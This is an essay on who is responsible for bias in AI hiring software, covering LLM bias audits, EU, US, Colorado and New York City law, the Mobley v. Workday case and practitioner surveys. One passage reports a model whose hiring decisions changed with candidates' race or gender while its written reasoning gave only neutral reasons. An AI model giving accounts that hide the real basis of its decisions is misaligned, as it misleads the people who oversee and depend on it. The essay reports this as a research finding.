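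Employer E licenses a screening platform from Vendor V. The platform includes a matching model from Company M, which Vendor V buys eighteen months into the contract. After the purchase, the model in use is no longer the version described in the original fairness documents. Employer E uses the cut-offs the vendor recommended and relies on the vendor's summary of tests on separate components. Then a recruiter notices that the system is rejecting candidates from certain groups at unusually high rates.

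Bias is hard to evaluate when it may exist only when the parts work together. Suppose the parser leaves the "degree" field blank when it doesn't recognise a foreign university, and the ranker treats a blank field as no degree. The parser has not rejected anyone, and the ranker scores complete records fairly. Testing each part alone could therefore miss that the combined system turns away people who studied abroad.

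Attribution means finding out which part or decision caused the disparity. In the fictional case, Vendor V points to the employer's cut-offs, and Employer E points to how the vendor's model weighs different qualifications. Neither can see the design choices that Company M made before the purchase.

Correcting a fault can be difficult even after someone has found it. The employer may have the legal duty to act, but only the vendor can change the model, and the vendor can't change the employer's settings. Nobody has agreed in advance who will coordinate the work or pay for it.

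Accountability fails when responsibility is spread across so many parties that none has both the knowledge and the control to make the whole system fair. In the fictional case, the employer's annual audit covered separate components, the vendor refuses a broader audit, citing trade secrecy, and candidates keep getting rejected even though everyone has met their individual obligations. The law may still offer a remedy. The online journal Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that lawyers already have models for holding several parties liable for one harm.

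Sharma and Molamohammadi reached these conclusions by searching the academic literature and reading laws from the European Union, New York City and Colorado. They did not measure any deployed system, so their paper explains how the four problems can arise but not how common they are. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated their proposed remedies empirically.

The claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated, seems too strong. If both vendors in the two-stage example shared their pass rates, anyone could see that the ranker contributed somewhat more to the disparity than the parser. In the case of the blank degree field, an auditor could fill in the missing degrees by hand, run the ranker again and see whether the gap disappeared. Cooperation would solve much of the attribution problem in such cases, but it would not settle who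 should correct the bias, because either vendor could remove it by changing its own product.

### What audits of hiring models have found

Researchers have measured bias in many language models by asking them to assess matched job candidates, though usually outside any employer's real system. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model decided whether to call back each candidate in 24,024 such pairs.

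The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

These gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. Callback rates of 50% for one group and 48% for the other would give a ratio of 0.96, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. The gaps could still affect many people when employers process millions of applications, and they would compound with disparities at other stages. The apparent reversal since 2023 relies on a single early model for comparison, so it is weaker evidence of a general trend than one might expect from the number of later models.

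The results of other audits differ from these and from each other. *BiasLab* cites an earlier study in which models favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in the four models they tested, including with Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with simple prompts, but gaps of up to 12 points with realistic ones.

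Part of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. According to a summary by Roy and colleagues, ties and the order in which candidates appeared had effects about as large as the demographic differences that auditors were trying to measure. An employer should therefore be wary of a vendor's claim that its model "passed a bias audit" if the audit asked for yes-or-no answers but the employer's software compares candidates side by side.

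Most of these tests also signal race through names alone, so they would miss any prejudice against applicants who write in African American English.

### When one model passes its work to another

A few studies have tested two steps in a row. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examined systems that search for the CVs that best match a job and then summarise them. In the worst case, changing the names and extracurricular activities that signalled race could remove about 70% of candidates at the search stage. Of those who remained, 20% received less favourable summaries. The rankings also moved considerably after small changes unrelated to demographics, so some of this was general unreliability and not racial bias.

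In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of artificial CVs, whose names suggested eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then scored applicants from 1 to 10 using the CV, the full summary or the assessment sentence alone.

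When the models scored CVs directly, some racial groups got consistently higher scores. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the assessment sentence, the differences between groups were no longer significant, so an audit of group averages would have found no problem. But individual scores became less stable. With a cut-off of 6, swapping one name for another changed GPT-4o-mini's decision 8.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% when it read the CV. For Gemma, the figure rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. These changes largely cancelled out in the averages because they helped some members of each group and hurt others.

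This is a serious warning about passing on only a model's verdict. The results for full summaries were less alarming. The decision changed 4.4% of the time with both models, which for GPT-4o-mini was better than reading the CV and for Gemma was slightly worse. The study used older models and artificial CVs, and no recruiters took part, so its percentages may not apply to a current system.

Much of the instability was not specific to names. Between 72% and 88% of the assessments that changed most when the name changed also varied a lot when the researchers reran the model with the same name. An employer could therefore find many of the unstable assessments, without knowing anyone's race, by processing each CV twice. It could then send those with different results to a person.

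### What a vendor's update does to an earlier test

Suppose the employer tests its system in January, when the parser and the ranker each have a ratio of 0.90. The overall ratio is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. In March the vendor updates the ranker, and its ratio falls to 0.85. The ranker still passes on its own, so the vendor may see no reason to warn anyone, but the overall ratio is now 0.765, which fails.

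Gao and colleagues' results show that changing the model can reverse the direction of bias. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, while GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, showed no significant difference. If an employer had adjusted its process in 2023 to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, the same adjustment would have made GPT-4o-mini's bias worse. These are separate models, but an employer that rents a screening service may see a switch between them as a routine update.

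An annual audit, such as the one New York City requires, can go out of date within weeks. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers update their models regularly and that customers may not be able to see the changes or reassess the system. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that vendors may not keep old versions and employers may not record their settings, in which case nobody can later reconstruct which version and settings led to a particular applicant's rejection. They recommend an audit at least every quarter and after every vendor update. Employers can only audit after every update if the vendor tells them about each one.

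### Can the employer simply test the outcomes?

An employer can still check for disparities without seeing inside the parser or the ranker, by counting how many people from each group apply and how many reach the shortlist. In the two-stage example, the disparity shows in the totals, 45% and 34.4%, which the employer can calculate without the vendors' help. The employer can also send matched pairs of CVs through the whole system, much as Gao and colleagues did with models they had no special access to.

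Testing outcomes can be a more reliable way to detect bias than relying on the system's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning gave only neutral-sounding reasons and never mentioned race or gender.

The reply is right that an employer that has never compared its shortlisting rates can't excuse itself by pointing to the vendor's trade secrets. But small employers often have too few applicants for this comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between shortlisting rates of 45% and 34.4% at the usual level of statistical significance, an employer would need about 330 applicants from each group. By the time a small firm had that many, the vendor would probably have updated the software several times.

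The employer also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many applicants won't say, and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that recruitment platforms may hold this data without having to share it. Matched CVs avoid both problems because the employer can create as many as it likes. But they test only the differences that someone thought to include, so a test that swaps names would not find the parser's trouble with foreign universities.

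The employer also can't tell from a gap in outcomes alone what caused it. Dwork and colleagues point out that testing a whole pipeline as a single unit would catch unfairness but give no explicit guidance on how to design any particular component. The employer can learn more by counting how many people each stage rejects, unless the vendor has bundled the stages into one product that returns only a final score.

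Even if the employer never finds the cause, it can change the cut-off, rewrite the prompt, stop comparing candidates side by side or have people read a sample of the rejected CVs. The most reliable correction that Karvonen and Marks found was to adjust the model's internal representations of race and gender towards a neutral midpoint, which kept the gap below 2.5 points in all their tests. An employer that rents a commercial model can't do this itself. If the vendor won't do it, the employer can still stop using the product, although switching may be expensive and a competitor's ranker may run on the same model.

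## How laws and contracts assign duties

The law and the contract between an employer and its vendor determine whether the employer has to act on a gap it finds in its shortlisting rates, and whether the vendor has to help.

A rule of this kind works only if the duty falls on someone who can carry it out. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation assumes people know about the risks they create and can control them. This assumption often fails in an AI supply chain, where different companies hold the knowledge and the control. Reed and colleagues write about banks, online platforms and data protection, mostly with AI agents in mind, but the description also fits an employer with a rented CV screener. (Microsoft, which sells AI models, funded the research. The proposals would extend duties to suppliers but leave the customer primarily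 responsible.)

Lawmakers can place a duty on the party that already has the information and control, or make that party share them with whoever has the duty. The main laws affecting hiring software vary widely in how far they do either.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Provider and deployer | Will apply to hiring from 2 December 2027 |
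| US federal discrimination law | Employer, and perhaps a vendor acting as its agent | In force, but with much less federal enforcement of some claims |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Developer and deployer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their purpose. Recruitment is a listed purpose, but general transcription and translation are not. These duties therefore apply to a speech recogniser that mistranscribes Black speakers' words only if its purpose is listed, such as assessing job interviews.

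As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028. The earlier date covers listed uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, made this change. European discrimination law already applies to employers in the meantime.

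Article 10 makes the provider, usually the vendor, responsible for the data. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where people will use the system. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. This duty falls on the right party when a vendor fine-tunes a screener on old CVs, because those CVs probably explain most of the gap between groups. It fits less well when a vendor rents a general model, because the vendor didn't collect the web pages used to train it and usually can't inspect them.

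To look for ethnic bias, a provider needs to know people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law normally forbids processing that information. Article 10 of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process it, under strict safeguards, if they can't find and correct bias in any other way. In its November 2025 draft of the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed extending this exception to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. The extension matters to employers because they receive job applications that the model's developer may never see.

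Under Article 25, a company can become a provider without building anything if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that tells a general chatbot to "rate this applicant from 1 to 10" may well be changing its purpose in this way. The employer would then have a provider's duties for a model it knows almost nothing about. The original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer without the information it needs to fulfil its duties.

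Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, tell applicants that it is being used, and assign its oversight to trained people with enough authority. They must also make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as they control those data. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. These are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain purposes in credit and insurance. A city council would need to do this assessment for its CV screener, but an ordinary supermarket chain would not.

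Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, including the type and origin of the training data. They must also keep more detailed documentation for the EU's AI Office, including any methods they used to detect bias. The documentation for other companies does not have to cover those methods, and an employer that buys a finished screening tool has no right to either set of documents.

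Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that duties built on disclosure by providers do not adequately address the problem of many hands. Their criticism concerns AI agents, but it applies to hiring software too. Under Article 53, the ranker's vendor can find out where a model's text came from, but the article doesn't require anyone to test the parser and ranker together. The parser may even fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task". One example in its preamble is turning unstructured data into structured data. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so a parser's vendor couldn't be sure of qualifying.

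### Employers under US federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other laws protect disabled people and people aged 40 or over. An applicant can claim that the employer discriminated on purpose, or that a seemingly neutral practice rejects one group more often than others. The second kind of claim, called disparate impact, matters more for software because it doesn't require proof of intent.

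A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps. The applicant must first identify a practice and show that it caused a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

An applicant rejected by a parser and a ranker will struggle with the first step, which is normally to identify the practice that caused the disparity. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, however, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. This helps applicants when a vendor sells both stages as a single product.

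A balanced final result doesn't excuse an unfair early stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate was no defence, because the law protects the individuals who failed the test. An employer with a parser ratio of 0.75 and a ranker ratio of 1.10 therefore couldn't use its overall ratio of 0.825 as a defence.

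Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that these laws assume an employer controls hiring from start to finish, which isn't true when it rents hiring software. But the employer still controls part of the process, and liability for outcomes gives it a reason to ask the vendor questions.

Federal agencies have meanwhile withdrawn from this area. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, the order's rationale was that disparate-impact liability forced employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact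 rules for organisations that receive federal money.

None of this changed Title VII. As Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute, so private applicants can still sue. But they lose the help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records during an investigation, whereas an applicant usually has to start a lawsuit to see them.

The administration has also opposed state laws on AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 a federal proposal criticised a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

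### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers in the sense the statute requires, as KMK Law's *Outsourcing Hiring Won't Outsource Risk* explains. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. On the facts Mobley alleged, Workday's software was not just applying the employers' criteria mechanically but "participating in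 the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The EEOC had supported the agent theory, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, HR Dive (2026) reported. Appeals courts in two other parts of the country have held that they can't, so applicants' rights may depend on where they sue.

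In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law, even for people outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She let a disability claim proceed too. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the software can screen out applicants through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday calls the claims false and denies that its tools make hiring decisions or consider protected traits.

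The latest dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability, and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Two companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or screened most of the people who joined. Its records contain no data on age, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated or whether Workday was an agent.

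Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence because most job applications fail, so applicants would report rejections from both sets of employers even if the features raised the rejection rate for older people. Testing for such an effect would require rejection rates by age, which the records can't provide. The applicants can't supply the evidence either, because they can't tell which features an employer had switched on.

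Chang argues that the agency theory should survive the changes in federal policy because it doesn't depend on the EEOC's views. Congress left the word "agent" undefined, so the word has its ordinary common-law meaning. An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. Control is the hardest element to establish, because an employer can't see or direct how Workday's model ranks people. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can reconfigure the software, override its decisions, audit its results or cancel the contract.

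This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it makes a vendor's liability depend partly on whether the employer has control over the vendor, which is the wrong test. The moral case for suing Workday is that it controls the model. A vendor that gave its customers no right to audit or override anything would arguably look less like an agent, even though it would have more influence over who gets hired.

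The theory is also harder to apply to companies further upstream. Chang would exclude those that only supply a tool, such as a database that does no scoring. The developer of a language model inside a vendor's ranker falls between these suppliers and the vendor. Its model helps produce the score, but the developer may have no dealings with the employer and may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring.

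### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, was signed by the governor on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, it covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and several other services.

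The new law mostly deals with information. A developer must give each deployer a description of the system's intended uses, its known limitations and risks, and the categories of training data as far as it knows them. It must also warn deployers about any update likely to affect the system's results in a relevant way. This warning could solve the problem of a vendor's March update invalidating a test done in January. Both sides must keep records for three years.

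Deployers must tell people beforehand that they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how the person can find out its name, version and developer. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision and access to the primary evidence, and must not simply accept the system's answer.

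If a parser left the "degree" field blank because it didn't recognise a foreign university, the applicant could use the right to correct data to have the record fixed and the decision reconsidered. But the law doesn't require anyone to correct scores or predictions, so an applicant whose dialect led to a low score could only ask for a review.

The law doesn't require either party to test for bias. A developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, so one that never compares error rates between groups has less to disclose. The definition of a developer also excludes a company whose component is used in a hiring system without its actual knowledge. This is fair to a model developer that could not have known, but it gives developers a reason not to ask how their components are used.

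The law is clearer than most on liability. Applicants can sue developers and deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the court divides the fault between them. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the employer 70% at fault for an extreme cut-off and the vendor 30% at fault for a biased ranker, the employer would owe $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the product in a way the vendor intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If an employer ranked applicants with a tool intended for scheduling interviews, the employer alone would be liable.

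Enforcement of the new disclosure duties may be limited. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber considers this too vague for businesses to plan around, and wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of any duties.

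California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover less. They apply only when a system makes a decision without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can avoid them by having someone who understands the output check it against other relevant information, and by giving that person authority to change the result. Colorado's rules apply if a score has more than a trivial influence on the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision.

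### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi. An employer may therefore be unable to meet its duties without the vendor's help.

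Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, much as a job applicant would. They found reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

Some of the 95% probably used no automated tool, and so broke no law. Others may have used one that the law doesn't cover, because the city's rules apply only where a tool's output decides the matter, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that it is exempt without telling anyone. The students may also have missed some documents. An outsider can't tell whether the absence of documents is lawful, which explains the study's title.

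Some of the missing notices are probably violations. New York's state comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. An employer can also have a selfish reason to stay silent, because a published bias audit with a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the penalty is at most $1,500 per violation, though it can accumulate daily.

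The audits that exist are often uninformative. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 of them, which found missing demographic data, unclear methods and unsuitable measures. Some audits reported the demographic makeup of successful candidates, when they should have reported whether the tool rejected equally qualified people from different groups at different rates. Audits can also differ in what they cover, because the law doesn't make clear whether "the tool" means the ranker alone or the parser, ranker and cut-off together.

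The required calculation can also understate disparities when an employer selects only a few applicants. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor divides the share of each group that scores above the median by the share for the highest-scoring group, which amounts to testing the tool with a cut-off that half the applicants pass. In the earlier example of different cut-offs, the ratio was 0.84 when half of the first group passed, but 0.58 when 1% did. An employer that interviews one applicant in a hundred could therefore publish a ratio of 0.84 when its actual ratio was closer to 0.58. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not help to assess the claim by Workday's older applicants.

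### What a contract can add

Where the law is silent, an employer can ask its vendor for promises.

| Promise | What the vendor agrees to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name the model and version, and give warning of updates | The vendor may not know what its own supplier did |
| Testing access | Let the employer run matched CVs and see how many people each stage rejects | It can't produce group data that nobody collected |
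| Repair | Correct a disparity by a deadline, or restore the old version | The vendor may be unable to change a rented model |
| Indemnity | Repay damages the employer has to pay | It is worthless if the vendor goes bankrupt |

The first three promises give the employer some of the information and control it lacks. Indemnity only transfers money between the parties. It may encourage the party that pays to be careful, but the applicant still doesn't get the job. It also can't remove the employer's liability, because applicants never agreed to the contract and can sue the employer regardless of its terms.

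Small employers will rarely get these promises by asking. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so losing one ordinary customer would hardly affect it. A vendor may likewise have little bargaining power with the much larger company whose language model it rents. Large employers and governments can negotiate better terms, and smaller customers may benefit if the vendor offers those terms to everyone.

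Legislators can offset some of this weakness by writing the terms themselves. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That would help the ranker's vendor deal with its model developer. The employer gets no equivalent agreement and has to rely on the product's instructions.

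Colorado also bars indemnity clauses that make one party pay for the other's own discrimination. In the $100,000 example, the vendor couldn't use its standard terms to recover its $30,000 from the employer, and the employer couldn't pass its $70,000 to the vendor. Both can still buy insurance. The restriction probably protects small employers most, since they are the least able to refuse such a clause. A vendor that has made the required disclosures can still seek indemnity if the employer used its product for a purpose the vendor never intended.

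### Whom the applicant should be able to sue

One argument for holding the deployer liable is that rejected job applicants know which employer turned them down but may never learn who made the software. The employer also chose the product, benefits from it and is the one party that can certainly stop using it. If renting software removed liability, employers would have a good reason to rent it. For reasons like these, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports, and Colorado's new law contains a similar rule.

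But making a small employer liable won't enable it to notice a disparity that takes about 330 applicants per group to detect. A vendor that combined results from 100 employers, each with 20 applicants per group, would have 2,000 per group. The vendor can also correct the product for all its customers at once. This is a strong argument for vendor liability where the fault is in the model, but a weaker one where customers choose different features and cut-offs, as Workday emphasises. A vendor can also combine results by group only if someone has recorded applicants' groups.

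Reed and colleagues favour sharing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The customer would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would answer for the risks they helped create. Sharing responsibility fits the evidence on where bias arises better than making either party responsible for everything. It also resembles Nissenbaum's view that several people can be answerable for one harm, though not equally.

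Sharing liability is fairer to the companies than to the applicant, who may have to pursue two defendants while each blames the other. If the vendor in the Colorado example went bankrupt, the applicant might collect only $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full $100,000 from either company, which can then try to recover the other's share.

Joint liability can make a company with money pay for one without, which is the usual objection to it. A careful vendor might have to cover most of the damages for an employer's reckless cut-off, and small vendors might leave the market. These are real drawbacks, but without joint liability the loss would fall on the person who had no part in the decision. Joint liability also makes the companies trace the fault, and they have the version histories, settings and test results. Colorado's law does not add to joint liability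 or remove it where existing law allows it.

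## Whom practitioners hold responsible

Laws and contracts assign most duties to companies, but whether anyone notices a disparity depends largely on the work of individual engineers and data workers. Many of them tell researchers that preventing unfair results is important but mainly someone else's job. If everyone at a vendor thinks this, a legal duty on the vendor may change little.

### A survey of people who work with language data

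Cunningham and colleagues surveyed 47 people in the United States in late 2023 who had produced text or speech datasets for NLP. They had worked on virtual assistants, speech recognition, sentiment analysis and similar products. In March 2024, five of them joined an online focus group to discuss the results.

Thirty-six of the 47 respondents (76.6%) had collected or annotated data for training models, but only 11 (23.4%) had worked on reducing bias in a dataset, the least common experience on the researchers' list. When asked how they tried to include diverse groups in their data, 28 said this didn't apply to their role or wasn't something they considered.

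Yet 36 respondents said that data science teams had an important or very important responsibility to build systems that represent users' experiences accurately. Most respondents therefore accepted that data teams in general have this duty, but few had done the work that most directly fulfils it. Some join a project too late to influence what data it collects, which may partly explain the gap. Asked about involving people from different communities, one respondent answered, "Not so far in my work, since data is usually already collected."

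The focus group suggested other reasons. A language engineer said that a bias, once found, could be expensive to correct and could damage the organisation's reputation, which gives an employer a reason not to look for one. Participants also mentioned short contracts and companies' tendency to seek the most data at the lowest cost before they think about diversity.

The survey asked who should make sure that safeguards exist against discriminatory, harmful or unfair AI. Respondents ranked six groups: federal policymakers, state and local governments, technology companies, data scientists and engineers, public-interest organisations, and users and the general public. The paper has no table of the results, but the researchers planned to ask the focus group why governments had ranked as most responsible and companies or engineers as least. In their discussion, they also mention a strong consensus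 that policymakers should lead, not private companies. Without the figures, readers can't tell how large the gap was, or whether respondents thought the public had a greater duty than the companies that build the systems.

Respondents who ranked engineers low may still have thought that engineers had a duty. Someone who believes that governments, companies and engineers all have heavy duties must still put one of them below the other two. The list also had no entry for deployers. A respondent who thought that an employer should answer for its own screening software could only choose technology companies or "users and the general public", neither of which fits well.

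In 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which described protections against algorithmic discrimination but created no legal duties. About 60% of respondents had never heard of these protections or were only slightly familiar with them, and 15% knew them very or extremely well. Still, 94% thought such a bill of rights was at least moderately important. They answered before federal agencies withdrew from this area in 2025, so a survey today might find less confidence in the federal government.

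### How far to trust these figures

The researchers recruited partly through networks of people interested in AI fairness, and 20 of the 47 respondents were Black. The researchers acknowledge that people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. If so, the share of all language data workers who have tried to reduce bias in a dataset may be lower than 23.4%. The focus group was even less typical, because the researchers chose its members for their thoughtful survey answers and only one was a language engineer. The others were two academic researchers, a biotechnology analyst and an economic planner.

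Some of the percentages can't be right, because no whole number of people out of 47 would produce them. The paper reports that 16.02% of respondents thought it would be hard to involve outside communities in annotation and 83.98% thought it feasible. Eight and 39 people would give 17.02% and 82.98%, so the reported figures look like typing errors. The 62.71% who called an AI bill of rights important or very important is harder to explain, since 29 people would be 61.70% and 30 would be 63.83%.

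A more serious discrepancy affects the main finding. The paper gives the share with experience of reducing dataset bias as 23.4%, or 11 people, but its focus-group questions give 6%, which would be three people. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Bias reduction is the rarest experience by either figure, but 23.4% isn't reliable as a precise estimate.

### Modularity as a reason for disowning duties

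For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, at universities and in open-source projects. The participants readily agreed that AI could cause harm, but they nearly always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with it.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, a standard practice in software since the 1970s. Programmers divide a large program into self-contained modules that others can use without knowing how they work inside. Someone who needs to sort a list of names, for example, can use a sorting module without reading its code. Modularity lets many people work on a program at once, and some studies have found that modular programs are easier to repair.

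Problems arise when engineers treat people in the same way as code. An engineer who doesn't need to know how a neighbouring module works can easily conclude that what the people working on it do with her module isn't her concern either.

One participant had built demonstrations of machine translation from existing components and published them for other engineers to build on. He didn't take full responsibility for the software framework they used, because he hadn't written it. He also didn't think it was his job to deal with biased translations. People who looked at his demonstrations cared about speed and accuracy scores, and he expected any engineer who used them to know about bias already. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". An engineer who used his demonstrations could easily make the same assumption about the next engineer, and a system that turns every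 gender-neutral "doctor" into a man could then reach the public without anyone having tested for it.

Participants who worked further from the final product found it easier to disown its effects. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. But working close to customers didn't always make participants feel more responsible. A team leader at a virtual reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

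This separation seems unavoidable as a product grows. A user experience researcher said that he knew all his team's current clients and that none did anything harmful, but he didn't expect to keep track of everyone if the product gained 10,000 clients.

Engineers paid attention to harms they could handle within a module, particularly privacy and narrow, measurable kinds of bias. One researcher on military AI worried about mathematical bias in weapons, but was less concerned about bias in his customers' choice of targets. In 75 interviews with people in technology, Widder (2024, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*) similarly found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers. In language AI, this probably makes it easier to get approval to compare word error rates than to ask whether an employer should be scoring interview transcripts at all.

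### Mediators, users and vague requirements

The same habit appears in older research. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, who saw themselves as mediators between powerful bodies that set the terms of a project, users who do what they like with the product, and AI systems that change in ways their makers don't control. Orr and Davis conclude that no single party can be in charge of AI ethics, so every stage needs guidance and oversight. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), even developers committed to preventing harm ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users.

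People can also fail to fulfil a duty because nobody has said clearly what it requires. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries, and some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Teams documented fairness requirements inconsistently, and often put model performance, deadlines and unfinished features ahead of fairness.

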